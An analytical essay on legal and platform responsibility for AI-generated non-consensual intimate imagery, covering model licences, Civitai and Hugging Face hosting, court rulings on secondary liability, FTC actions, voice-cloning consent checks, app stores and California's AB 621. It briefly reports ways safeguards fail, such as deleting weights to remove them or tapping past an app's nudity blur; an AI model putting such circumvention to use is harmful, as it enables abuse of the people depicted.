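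### What the Stable Diffusion licence forbids

Stable Diffusion's 2022 licence is one of the OpenRAIL licences, which let people use and alter a model freely except for a list of forbidden purposes. It bans using the model to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others" and to spread false content in order to harm people. The computer scientist Peter Henderson and the law professor Mark Lemley quote these clauses in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) and write that licences for open image models almost universally contain terms that would prohibit non-consensual intimate imagery. The clauses they quote don't mention such imagery by name, however, and a man who made a fake nude and showed it to nobody might argue that he had harassed no one.

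Anyone who shares the model or a modified version must impose the same restrictions on the next user, so in principle the rules apply to everyone who downloads an altered copy. But someone has to enforce them, and the obvious candidate is Stability AI, which granted the licence.

By late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no AI developer that had sued for damages or an injunction to enforce such terms. Some had suspended accounts, but that doesn't stop people from using a model they have already downloaded. Henderson and Lemley doubt that cost explains the lack of lawsuits, because many of the companies are very large and some lawyers would take the worst cases for free. They suspect that the legal case is weak.

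### Whether there is anything to license

A licence relies on copyright, which lets the owner sue someone who breaks the conditions even if the two never made a contract. Henderson and Lemley doubt that AI developers have a copyright to rely on. A model's weights are billions of numbers that a training program has calculated, so a court might consider them purely functional, and copyright does not protect functional things. Developers probably don't own the images their models produce either.

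A developer could still argue that the user had agreed to a contract, but someone who downloads a reposted copy without the terms hasn't agreed to one. Some American courts also refuse to enforce contracts that forbid copying that copyright law allows. Henderson and Lemley expect this to be a bigger problem for clauses against building competing models than for clauses against abuse. They don't think developers could rely on laws against hacking or breaking digital locks instead.

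Henderson and Lemley worry partly that policymakers take these clauses at face value. When a US agency asked whether open models could harm people's rights, Meta pointed to its list of forbidden uses for Llama 2. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI to forbid and have developers put more effort into technical measures.

Danish Contractor and colleagues, who proposed licences of this kind, argued that ethical guidelines are hard to enforce and that a licence could make the same conditions legally binding. No court has yet ruled that a licence can't do this. A company with lawyers may comply to avoid becoming the test case, and a host can delete a file for breaching a licence without asking a judge. Henderson and Lemley themselves regret that the clauses against abuse may fail, since developers have few other tools. These are good reasons for a developer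 to include the clauses, but much weaker reasons to believe that the clauses will stop an anonymous user. Nobody has ever sued to enforce them, and an anonymous user has little to fear from a lawsuit.

### Models of real people on Civitai

Civitai opened in November 2022 and had about 3 million registered users two years later. Its rules strictly prohibited "portraying people in any mature or suggestive context".

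Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 models there that their creators had tagged "Celebrity", which users had downloaded a total of 14.9 million times. They also searched Civitai and Hugging Face for versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux, discarded those with few downloads, and read the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349. About 2,080 of these were for making images of real people, and Civitai hosted all but 197 of those models. Of the people depicted, 96% were women.

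The "Celebrity" tag was applied loosely, including to a woman with fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram. A fairly small group of 2,804 accounts uploaded the models, and one of those accounts uploaded 975.

Hawkins and colleagues write in their abstract that such models violated the hosts' terms, but they qualify this in their detailed analysis. Hugging Face prohibited content published without the explicit consent of the people represented. None of the model descriptions the researchers examined mentioned consent, so all 197 models there probably broke the rule. Civitai's rule applied to the pictures on its pages, not to what a model could produce. A creator could upload a LoRA of an actress, tag it "sexy" and include a fully clothed sample image without violating the rule's wording. The researchers concluded that many Civitai models violated the intent of the rules but not their text,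 and they give no count of violations.

Creators had tagged 4,998 of the "Celebrity" models "sexy" and 77 "nude". The researchers made no images, so they could not measure how many models could produce explicit images or how many people used them to do so. The tag counts are probably too low, because creators who wanted to keep their models online had a reason to avoid explicit words.

Civitai enforced its ban on photorealistic depictions of minors much better, and the researchers found no models designed to make them. The company also reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material, so it could evidently screen uploads when it considered the matter serious enough.

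### Paying for a likeness

In late 2023, Civitai began letting users post "bounties", which are paid requests for a model or image. The reward was in Buzz, a virtual currency that cost a dollar per thousand. Many of the early requests were for celebrities and influencers, but 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* found at least one for a private person with no significant online presence.

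Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, analysed 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025. Of these, 323 asked for the likeness of a real person, and 289 of those were for a woman. Twenty-four of the 323 were openly sexual. Others could also have led to sexual images, because most bounties on the site asked for a LoRA, which anyone who has the file can reuse to make pictures not described in the request.

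Civitai displayed a notice on some of these requests, stating that it allowed only non-sexual images and non-commercial use. The notice appeared on 86% of the non-sexual requests for real people but only 58% of the sexual ones. In August 2024 Civitai banned all bounties for real people. Users kept posting them, and Ghosh and colleagues report that some were still on the site when they wrote their paper.

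In three cases the requester claimed to want a model of himself or herself. In a fourth, other users questioned the ethics of the request, and the requester answered that the photos showed his wife. As with a consent checkbox, nobody could check what the requester said, and the woman in the photos had no way to confirm or deny that she had agreed.

### The loss of the card processor

Card companies had tolerated Civitai for some time. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* reported that the payment company Stripe refused to serve the adult industry but processed payments for Civitai, so Stripe, too, applied its rule inconsistently.

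By 2025, payment companies were pressing Civitai to change. It banned depictions of incest, self-harm and some fetishes, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It also stopped people from earning money on content showing real people and made such content harder to find. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that Civitai lost its card processor anyway and that users could no longer buy Buzz by card from 23 May 2025.

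On 22 May, Civitai announced that it was removing every model and image of a real person, including non-sexual ones. In its *Policy Update* (2025), the company called this "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said it had to finish within the week, a deadline set by those partners. Civitai also cited new AI regulations in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, and these may have influenced the decision.

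The pressure changed what Civitai's rule applied to. The old rule required someone to judge whether a picture was suggestive, and it did not restrict the models themselves. Under the new rule, a moderator only has to check whether the person depicted is real. Creators had already tagged more than 34,000 models "Celebrity", so Civitai could have used those tags to enforce such a rule years earlier.

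The new rule is also much broader than the problem, since it removed harmless portraits along with the models that people used for fake nudes. The payment companies had also objected to fetishes involving nobody real, so they were not simply defending consent. According to Catenaa's *Civitai Adds Crypto After Card Ban on AI Content* (2025), Civitai began selling Buzz for cryptocurrency, so it did not depend on those companies completely.

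### Where the removed models went

Many creators moved their models to a similar site, Tensor.Art. In July 2025 it also restricted pornographic and celebrity models, again because of payment companies, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported.

Users also turned to Hugging Face, where 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* counted over 5,000 models that they had reuploaded after Civitai banned them. That is about 25 times as many as Hawkins and colleagues had found there, although they had counted only the more popular versions of two model families. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that one prolific uploader's profile mentioned ties to a project archiving Civitai's models. Hugging Face told Transformer that its team was always working to identify content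 that broke its guidelines, and encouraged people to report it.

Other models moved to torrents, which copy files directly between users' computers. *It Takes a Forum* found guides on 4chan with torrent links to 156 LoRAs of 141 female celebrities. Talk of models and similar resources on 4chan rose briefly in July and August 2025, which the paper interprets as a possible effect of Civitai's ban. Its data begin in June, after the ban, so the rise cannot be compared with the months before the ban. Users' comments are better evidence. One user complained that, since the ban, people had to make their own private LoRAs, and that he couldn't find any for two of the women he wanted. The ban apparently made some models harder to get, at least for people who could not train their own.

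Victims are also worse off when this abuse moves underground. A woman can at least report a public page with her name on it, but Shultz (2026) argues in *Who Gets Deepfaked?* that laws requiring websites to take down fake nudes cannot reach images that people make in private with downloaded tools.

### The open-source objection

Many open-source developers object to being held responsible for what others do with their models. They publish weights so that researchers can study a model and users can adapt it without sending their pictures to a large company. Once the weights are out, developers can't monitor or recall the copies. Built-in safeguards help only a little, because users can alter the weights. Henderson and Lemley cite research in which deleting 3% of a model's weights removed its safeguards. If developers were liable for every later misuse, their only safe choice would be not to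 publish. Large companies that keep their models on their own servers would survive such a rule, but universities and small developers might give up.

"Deepfakes on Demand" gives this argument some support. In the sample examined more closely, about 7% of the Stable Diffusion versions were for making images of real people, and under 4% had names that advertised sexual content. For Flux, 29% were for making images of real people, but most versions still had some other purpose.

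AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation, supported adding a ban on non-consensual sexual deepfakes to the EU's AI Act, but it accepts much of the objection. Writing for AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) warned in *Addition to the AI Act* that holding a company liable for "every conceivable use of its product" would be a serious problem. They would hold liable anyone who builds on a model and strips out its safeguards, not the original developer.

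However, they would protect only developers who already had adequate safeguards. They ask for technical measures that prevent non-consensual sexual images, regular testing, and a way for users to report weaknesses. A licence with a list of forbidden uses would not be enough. They would spare systems whose safeguards take "considerable effort" to bypass, but the safeguards in an open-weight model often take very little, so a strict regulator could still penalise some of the developers they want to protect. The EU ban has its own rule for open releases.

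### Hosts that keep control

The objection depends on the developer having lost control over how the model is used. Stability AI loses that control once somebody downloads Stable Diffusion. But the objection is a poor excuse for someone who trains a LoRA on photos of a named woman and tags it "nsfw", because that person chose both the subject and the use.

A host has partial control over the models it distributes. It can't recall files that people have already downloaded, but it can read the models' names and tags, stop offering the files, and ban the accounts that upload the most. Civitai could remove models from its own site without solving the problem of controlling open models.

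Hosts reasonably complain about the cost of checking models. Hugging Face had more than 1.2 million by early 2025, and a person's name on a model does not show whether that person agreed to it. If hosts were liable for every file as soon as it was uploaded, they would probably delete satire and consensual portraits to be safe. This is a good argument for giving hosts time to find and review files, but it is much less persuasive once somebody has reported a particular file.

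Hugging Face has even more control over its Spaces, small web apps that let visitors use a model without downloading it. The images pass through the platform, so a filter could block them, as on any hosted service. In July 2026 the research group AI Forensics published an audit of these apps. Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*, reports that seven of the nine most-used image editors produced a fake nude in response to a simple request. According to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design*, only 3% of the Spaces it audited showed any sign of checking the images they produced, although Hugging Face's policies prohibit non-consensual intimate imagery.

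AI Forensics also set up its own Spaces and found that 73% of the requests it monitored were sexual, and that 83% of those were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise someone. These requests may not be typical of the whole platform. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), who wrote the report, relied partly on an AI model to classify the material, and they draw no legal conclusions about Hugging Face or the people who created the Spaces. Sarah El Haïry, France's high commissioner for children, referred the matter to the European Commission, the French media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the French police service that takes reports of illegal online content.

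## The case for holding the user responsible, in courts and at the FTC, 2023–2026

Open-source developers think that the abuser, not the supplier, should answer for abuse. Social media companies, gun makers and an internet provider have made similar arguments in the US Supreme Court since 2023, and all three won without a dissenting vote.

The argument for holding the user responsible is that someone who uses a lawful product to hurt another person has decided to do it, and the seller has not. Noel Francisco, who argued for the gun makers, told the ABA Journal that his client was "not legally responsible for criminals misusing that product to hurt people". Cory Andrews similarly says in the Washington Legal Foundation's *In WLF Victory, Supreme Court Clarifies Limits of Aiding-and-Abetting Liability* (2025) that helping a crime takes more than "the routine sale of a legal product" that a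 criminal might occasionally use.

On this view, a company's knowledge of misuse matters little, because any company with enough customers knows that some of them will break the law. If that knowledge made it liable, it would have to watch everyone or stop selling, and either would harm lawful users. A usage restriction sensibly divides responsibility, since the company tells users what it forbids and keeps the right to cut them off, while users decide whether to obey. A second argument is that legislatures, rather than courts, should set safety duties. In Mexico's suit against the gun industry, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected that Mexico wanted to turn courts into "common-law regulators", imposing precautions that legislatures had declined to require.

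### A terrorist attack and three platforms

In 2017 a gunman acting for ISIS killed Nawras Alassaf and 38 other people in an Istanbul nightclub. Alassaf's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a US law that allows suits against anyone who aids and abets international terrorism by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". They alleged that the companies knew ISIS was recruiting and raising money on their platforms, recommended its posts to people likely to be interested, and earned advertising revenue from those posts.

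The Supreme Court ruled against the family in 2023. According to the official summary in Justia's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the family had adequately alleged that the companies knew they played some part in ISIS's activities, but not that the companies had culpably taken part in the attack. The recommendation software treated ISIS posts like any others, and the family could identify no duty requiring the companies to close the accounts of customers who used the service for crime. Amy Howe's *Supreme Court rules Twitter not liable for ISIS content* (2023) quotes Justice Clarence Thomas comparing the platforms to "cell phones, email, or the internet generally", which criminals also use.

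Courts weigh knowledge and assistance together, so strong evidence of one can make up for weaker evidence of the other. The family's most specific allegation was that Google had reviewed and approved ISIS videos for a programme that shared advertising revenue. It failed because the family didn't state in the complaint how much money Google had shared, how many accounts it had approved or what the videos contained.

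A nudify service could use very little of this reasoning. It sells fake nudes, so its software doesn't treat them like any other content. Thomas's opinion also protects companies that failed to act, but a hosted service acts every time its servers make an image. A victim who knows which service made her picture can tie that service directly to the harm, while the family could show only a distant connection between the platforms and the attack. The ruling would be more useful to a general image editor that had only failed to block some requests.

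### Guns, morphine and the ordinary merchant

Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers in 2021 over weapons that traffickers had bought from US dealers and delivered to drug cartels. The federal Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 bars most suits against gun makers for crimes committed with their products. Mexico relied on an exception for companies that knowingly break gun laws, so it had to show that the manufacturers had aided and abetted illegal sales.

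In 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's lawsuit against Smith & Wesson. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the Court that an ordinary merchant isn't liable for customers' crimes merely because he knows that some of them will misuse his goods. He becomes liable if he goes beyond selling on the open market and takes steps to "promote" the crime and "make it his own" (excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy, *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson*, 2025).

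Kagan's example of a guilty seller was Direct Sales, a mail-order pharmacy whose conviction the Court upheld in 1943. The average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year. Direct Sales sold one small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, gave him special discounts for his largest orders and used high-pressure sales methods. It kept doing so after the Bureau of Narcotics warned it that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a supplier.

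Mexico's allegations about design and marketing come closest to the dispute over AI products. Kagan's opinion in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) notes that Colt sold a pistol called "El Jefe" and another bearing the image of the revolutionary Emiliano Zapata. Mexico said that such guns appealed to cartel members. Kagan replied that they might also appeal to "millions of law-abiding Hispanic Americans". She was equally brief in rejecting the complaint that criminals could remove the guns' serial numbers, because failing to improve a design does not show that the maker joined in the crime.

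Her reply suggests asking of any advertisement whether it could plausibly be aimed at law-abiding customers. A slogan offering sharper portraits easily could be. "See Anybody Nude" is much harder to defend, because law-abiding customers would want nude images only of people who had consented, not of "anybody".

AI companies should be careful about relying on this case, though. The gun makers sold to distributors, who sold to dealers, and Mexico gave no good reason to think that the gun makers knew which dealers were breaking the law. A hosted AI service deals with its users directly. In addition, the 2005 law covers only firearms. The Volokh Conspiracy notes that Mexico had to argue aiding and abetting because proof of negligence was not enough under that law. Someone suing an AI company can still argue that it was negligent or that its product was defective, as the teenager suing ClothOff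 intends to. Justice Jackson expressly left open whether the gun makers' practices might count as aiding and abetting under other laws.

### What Cox did about its subscribers

Cox's victory over Sony in March 2026 is the most helpful of the three decisions for a company with a usage restriction, partly because Cox won despite a mixed enforcement record. In about two years, Sony's agent sent Cox 163,148 notices of suspected piracy. According to the Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), Cox's system began with warnings, moved on to suspensions and allowed termination after 13 notices. Cox terminated only 32 subscribers for piracy in that period, but hundreds of thousands for nonpayment. Sony also had statements from Cox employees who didn't want to act on the notices because it would cost the company revenue. Cox responded that its warnings and suspensions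 had ended 98% of the piracy identified to it.

A jury had awarded Sony $1 billion against Cox, but Justice Thomas, writing for seven justices, found Cox not liable because Sony had not shown that Cox intended the piracy. Under his opinion, Sony could prove intent only by showing that Cox induced infringement, which requires active encouragement "through specific acts", or that it provided a service tailored to infringement.

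In the opinion, Thomas mentions Cox's contractual ban on piracy only in his account of the facts. When he explains why Cox did not induce infringement, he cites the lack of any evidence that Cox had promoted piracy, and its warnings, suspensions and terminations. Cox probably did not need those measures to win. An internet connection has many lawful uses, and a company that had never promoted piracy or warned anyone about it would apparently have won too.

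Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected that the majority had ruled out other grounds for liability, such as aiding and abetting, without explaining why. Under the majority's rule, she wrote, a provider could sell a connection without risking liability to a customer who says his last provider cut him off for years of piracy. Cox could also abandon its system of warnings. A rule meant to protect honest suppliers would give them less reason to enforce their own terms.

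Sotomayor would have asked whether Cox intended to help particular infringers. A court could infer that intent if Cox was substantially certain that a customer would infringe and served him anyway, just as it could infer intent from handing someone a gun knowing that he will shoot. But Sony's notices identified only a connection, which a whole household or a regional internet provider's thousands of customers might share. The operators of many AI services have far more information. If a service has user accounts, its operator can link each uploaded photo and request to one account and see when the same person keeps trying to digitally undress classmates.

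Copyright scholars have also criticised the majority. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, points out that no earlier case had limited liability to inducement and tailoring. He also thinks that Thomas ignored the difference between selling a video recorder, which ends the maker's involvement, and running a service, whose operator can cut off a customer after learning what the customer is doing. Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, write that the opinion "mangles the ordinary meaning of 'intent'".

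Sellers of products designed around misuse face more risk from inducement than from the tailoring test. The tailoring test is lenient, since a nudify site could claim that it can serve consenting couples even if few of its customers fit that description. Its advertising would be much harder to defend. The decision also interprets copyright law, so a court hearing a claim about fake nudes would not have to apply it.

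### Section 230 and content that an AI system makes

Some companies never have to argue about intent because of Section 230, a 1996 US law. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of content that other people provide, which protects the service from most liability for that content. This protection doesn't depend on what the service's terms forbid or whether it enforces them. The law has exceptions for federal crimes and intellectual property, so it could not have protected the founder of pcTattletale from prosecution or Cox from copyright claims.

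Section 230 applies fairly clearly to a company that hosts a model file a user trained and uploaded. Its reach is disputed when a company's own system generates the harmful text or image, because the law doesn't protect anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the content. When the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google*, a companion to the Taamneh case, in February 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that an AI system that writes poetry goes beyond selecting other people's material and might not be protected. Amy Howe reported that the Court then avoided deciding how far Section 230 reaches. Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, the legislators who wrote the law, have said it doesn't cover generative AI.

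Supporters of protecting developers from liability answer that a model produces nothing until a user prompts it. They compare its output to search snippets and autocomplete suggestions, which software also assembles from what other people have written. If developers were liable for every false sentence a user could get a chatbot to produce, they might withdraw useful tools or make them refuse far too many requests.

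That comparison is reasonable when a user pastes in an insult and asks for it to be rephrased, but it is much weaker for a fake nude. The user supplies the face and the request, but the model generates the body, which is what makes the picture harmful. It is hard to see how the service would not be responsible for creating the picture at least "in part". The same difficulty applies to the suits against xAI over images made by its chatbot Grok.

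### Rytr and the means of deception

The argument for holding users responsible has also prevailed at the FTC, though only after a change of leadership. Rytr sold an AI writing assistant with dozens of uses, including a "Testimonial & Review" tool that turned a few words about a product into a finished review for the subscriber. In September 2024 the FTC brought a complaint against Rytr as part of "Operation AI Comply", a set of five cases described in Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*.

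Rytr had not posted any reviews itself, so the FTC relied partly on its "means and instrumentalities" theory, under which a company can be liable for giving someone else the means to deceive consumers. In the classic example, a 1922 Supreme Court case, an underwear manufacturer labelled its products as wool when many contained very little. The shopkeepers knew the truth, but the labels deceived their customers, and the Court held the manufacturer responsible.

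A writing tool, unlike a false label, can be used without deceiving anyone. The FTC tried to show that Rytr's tool was itself deceptive by arguing that it added specific details the subscriber had never supplied, so the resulting review would almost certainly be false. The agency alleged that some subscribers had produced tens of thousands of reviews and, according to Broadband Breakfast, concluded that the tool's "likely only use" was to help subscribers post fake reviews in bulk. In its complaint, the FTC also alleged that the service was unfair.

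The commissioners split three to two. Andrew Ferguson, dissenting, argued that an honest customer could use the tool to draft an honest review, and that the FTC was condemning a general technology because someone might commit fraud with it. He thought the older cases covered products that were deceptive in themselves or suppliers who knew about the fraud. Melissa Holyoak, also dissenting, objected that the complaint showed no actual injury to consumers and gave too little weight to the tool's benefits.

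The dissenters were right that the complaint offered little evidence of harm, since a subscriber might generate thousands of drafts and post none of them. But no one could honestly review tens of thousands of purchases, and the volume is reminiscent of the quantities of morphine that Direct Sales sold to one doctor. The FTC lacked the other kinds of evidence in that case, such as special discounts for the worst customers or a warning that the seller had ignored.

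Rytr settled without admitting liability. According to the FTC's announcement, the order barred it from selling any service dedicated to or promoted for generating reviews. JD Supra's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* describes the ban more broadly, as covering any AI product "capable of" generating reviews. Almost any chatbot can write a review, so a ban based on capability would have kept Rytr out of general writing software.

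The FTC withdrew the order on 22 December 2025. Its only two active members were then Ferguson, who had become chair, and Mark Meador, according to Wiggin and Dana's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order* (2025). They concluded that the facts in the complaint did not show a violation of the FTC's statute, and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation because it gave consumers no benefit. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed the agency to review its past orders for such burdens, and Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes the withdrawal as the first action under that directive. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) quotes the agency's objection to condemning a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner".

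No court considered the theory, and a future commission could revive it. The withdrawal mostly reflects the fact that a dissenter from 2024 had become chair. But while the FTC holds this position, the developer of a general tool faces much less risk of FTC action, provided that it doesn't make false claims about its safeguards.

### Voice cloning and a declaration of consent

The FTC had also considered writing a version of the means and instrumentalities theory into a rule. In February 2024 it adopted a rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies, and proposed extending it to the impersonation of individuals. The proposal would also have made it illegal to supply goods or services while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone would use them for unlawful impersonation. "Reason to know" is far easier to meet than the culpable participation the Supreme Court had required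 in Taamneh nine months earlier.

Voice cloning was an obvious target because fraudsters can imitate someone's voice from a short recording and pose as a relative in trouble. Cloning products also have good uses, such as narrating audiobooks or restoring a voice lost to illness.

In early 2025, Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, tested whether six voice-cloning products would clone a speaker's voice without that speaker's consent. Using publicly available audio, its researchers easily made clones with four of them: ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo. These four had no technical way of checking consent and only required the researchers to tick a box declaring that they had the legal right to clone the voice. Cloning was harder with the other two, because Descript asked for a recorded statement of consent and Resemble AI required a user's first clone to come from audio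 recorded in real time.

Neither of those checks is foolproof, but two competitors used them to get more than the customer's word, which weakens the usual excuse that a company cannot know whether a speaker has agreed. The test covered only six products, too few to describe the whole industry, and it measured how easy it was to make a clone, not how often customers used clones for fraud.

The choice of legal test matters most here. Under the reasoning in Taamneh and Cox, the four companies would probably not be liable for a stranger's fraud, because voice cloning has real lawful uses and omitting a check is only a failure to act. That approach spares audiobook narrators inconvenience. Under the proposed FTC rule, a company that had read enough reports of cloned voices in scams might have had "reason to know". The rule would have given the companies a reason to copy Descript, though it would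 probably have made things harder for small developers and for customers who have innocent recordings of people who can no longer consent.

### Products promoted for unlawful use

None of the main authorities for this view would protect a company that promotes the abuse. Under Kagan's reasoning, an ordinary merchant loses protection when he promotes the crime. Thomas reaffirmed that file-sharing companies could be liable for marketing their software as a tool for piracy. Sotomayor thought his rule far too lenient, but acknowledged in a footnote that it would still allow claims against providers that "design their service to facilitate infringement" or promote it as friendly to infringement.

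The Supreme Court applied this principle in 1911. The Kalem Company had made a short silent film of the novel *Ben-Hur* without permission and sold copies to distributors, who supplied them to cinemas. Kalem pointed out that it had not shown the film publicly itself and that a buyer could watch it privately without infringing. In a passage that Ochoa reproduces, the Court accepted that sellers of ordinary goods are not responsible merely because they are indifferent to what buyers do with them. But Kalem had "invoked by advertisement" the use that broke the law, and public showings were the film's most conspicuous purpose.

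A clause forbidding cinemas to show *Ben-Hur* would have looked absurd alongside those advertisements. Briver's consent rule has much the same problem, because the slogan "See Anybody Nude for FREE" contradicts it.

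## App stores, card networks and advertisers, 2024–2026

Most makers of undressing apps never have to defend themselves in court, but they need an app store to carry the app, a card network to collect the money and somewhere to advertise. The companies that provide these services can cut an app maker off from its customers within hours, and their own rules usually allow it. Critics accuse Apple, Google and Meta of forbidding a use while earning money from it, as the app makers do.

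### How a face-swap app passes review

App stores have strict written policies. *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, a report by the US watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, quotes some of them. Google Play bans apps that "degrade or objectify people", such as apps that claim to undress them, even as a prank. Apple bans "overtly sexual or pornographic material" and anything "just plain creepy". The developer describes the app and supplies the information that determines its age rating. The store checks the app before publishing it and afterwards relies heavily on complaints.

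Google's example covers apps that claim to undress people, and a face-swap app makes no such claim. Indicator quotes a typical description: "Want to make your friends laugh? Then you've found the right app!" A reviewer who swaps the faces of two clothed people will see the app work as described. To learn whether it will also put a face on a nude body, the reviewer has to upload a nude picture, as Daffalla and colleagues did. Eric Zeng, a co-author of their study, told Indicator that the underlying models were not designed to avoid this use and that neither the developers nor the stores were taking the necessary precautions.

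Approval can also go out of date. If an app sends photos to a model on the developer's server, the developer can replace the model or switch off a filter without changing the app that the store approved.

### The January 2026 count

For its January report, the Tech Transparency Project searched both stores for words such as "nudify" and "undress". It tested dozens of the top results, along with apps from a list that CNBC had shared. The researchers used AI-generated pictures of women who do not exist. They asked image and video generators to undress a clothed woman, and face-swap apps to put her face on a nude body. They used only free features, and if an app had none, they looked at the templates on its home screen.

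They found 55 such apps on Google Play and 47 in the App Store, including 38 that were in both, for a total of 64 different apps. The analytics firm AppMagic estimated that people had downloaded them 705 million times and that they had earned $117 million. Each store takes up to 30% of in-app purchases, so their combined share could have been as much as $35 million. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the money came from undressing people, because the figures cover everything the apps do, and many customers presumably paid for talking avatars or dance videos.

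Several of the apps had usage restrictions that made no difference in the tests. DreamFace, which has more than 10 million downloads, forbids sexually explicit content in its terms, but it turned a photo of a woman in a café into a video of her dancing topless. The developer of another app, AI Dress Up, had built the difficult part of a safeguard, a nudity detector, but let users bypass it. The app blurred its own nude output and displayed the warning "+18 content detected", then showed the picture to anyone who tapped the screen.

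A representative of that developer, the Polish company Bizo Mobile, admitted that "the app should not behave in this way" and said it had released a corrected Android version the same day. Swapify, whose terms forbid "lewd" content, called its own failure a "potential edge case or enforcement gap". Bizo Mobile's response is some evidence that it was careless rather than acting deliberately, because an operator who wanted people to make fake nudes would have had little reason to fix the app so quickly.

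Google removed 31 apps after receiving the list. Apple said it had removed 28, though the researchers counted 27. Each company removed more than half of the apps identified in its store, which suggests it could have found many of them itself by running the same simple tests. Some of the remaining apps also seem to have changed under the pressure. When the Tech Transparency Project tested DreamFace and another app, RemakeFace, again a few months later, neither produced a nude.

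### Search results, advertisements and age ratings

In April 2026 the Tech Transparency Project published a follow-up, *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*. Its researchers used new accounts to search each store for seven terms, including "deepnude", "face swap" and "adult AI", and tested the first ten results for each. The searches returned 46 different apps in the App Store and 49 on Google Play. Of these, 18 in the App Store and 20 on Google Play could show a woman nude or scantily clad, about 40% in each store. These figures describe what someone looking for such an app would find, not the share of all photo apps that can do this.

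The nudify apps that the searches turned up had 483 million downloads and more than $122 million in lifetime revenue. Both figures again cover all uses of the apps. The researchers found 31 that were rated suitable for minors. FaceTool, rated for all ages on Google Play, put a clothed woman's face on a topless body without warning. Google replied that the International Age Rating Coalition, not Google, sets the ratings on Google Play.

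The stores also helped people find these apps. In three of the App Store searches, the top result was an advertisement for a nudify app. The terms of one advertised app, DuoFace's FaceSwap Video, forbade "pornographic" and "indecent" content, but the app swapped a woman's face into a topless video. Two of the Google Play searches displayed a row of sponsored apps, one of which offered a template called "AI remove clothes". Apple's autocomplete suggestions led to nine nudify apps, and Google's led to two.

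In Taamneh, the Supreme Court excused platforms whose recommendation software treated terrorist posts like any others, and the app stores could make the same argument about autocomplete. Advertisements are harder to excuse because Apple sells and places all the advertising in its store and has a separate rule against promoting adult themes, which gave it another opportunity to look at the app. Still, selling an advertisement to an app that calls itself a face swapper is much less culpable than pressuring a doctor to buy morphine.

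Apple removed 15 apps after this report and Google removed seven. Neither company explained how the apps had passed review.

The count's one weakness is that it includes apps that would only put a woman in a bikini. The Tech Transparency Project considers this a breach of Google's rule against degrading people, but some developers disagreed. Kindroid, a companion chatbot app, refused to make a topless picture but made one in a bikini. The company said its filter was working "exactly as designed" and that users bear "sole responsibility" for the content they seek. A lawyer for Reface said Google had investigated the app after the January report and found that it complied with every policy. Making a picture of a stranger in a bikini without asking can be abusive, but a store that removed every app able to do it would also remove virtual fitting rooms for swimwear.

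### California's AB 621

San Francisco learned from suing nudify sites that their operators are hard to find and that existing law did not reach the companies that kept them in business. To change this, City Attorney David Chiu sponsored the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 621* (2025), which covers both the services and their suppliers. The governor signed it in October 2025.

The law defines a "deepfake pornography service" as a website, app or other service whose "primary purpose" is to create digitally faked sexual images of real people. It treats the operator as having both created and intentionally disclosed the images, which settles, for these services, whether returning a picture to a single customer counts as disclosure. The law also presumes that the operator knew the person depicted had not consented, unless the operator can produce that person's express written consent.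 The person depicted must have signed an agreement that describes the material, so a box ticked by the customer does not count.

California's AB 621 also bars a service from defending itself by pointing to a statement that users may not make such images without the depicted person's consent. Briver's consent rule would therefore not be a defence to a claim under this law.

Suppliers are liable if they knowingly facilitate the abuse or recklessly aid it. Because outsiders can rarely prove what a company knew, the law presumes a violation when two conditions are met:

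- A person depicted in the images, or a public prosecutor, has sent the company evidence that it is enabling an unlawful service. The evidence must go to the company's published customer service email or another designated channel, and must name the service, describe what the company does for it and include the sender's contact details.
- The company has failed to take "all necessary steps" to stop within 30 days of receiving the evidence. A court can allow more time for a police investigation.

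The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis prepared for legislators, describes this presumption as rebuttable, so a company could still try to show that it did not act knowingly or recklessly. A prosecutor can seek $25,000 per violation, or $50,000 if the company acted with malice. The unfair competition law that San Francisco used in 2024 capped the penalty at $2,500.

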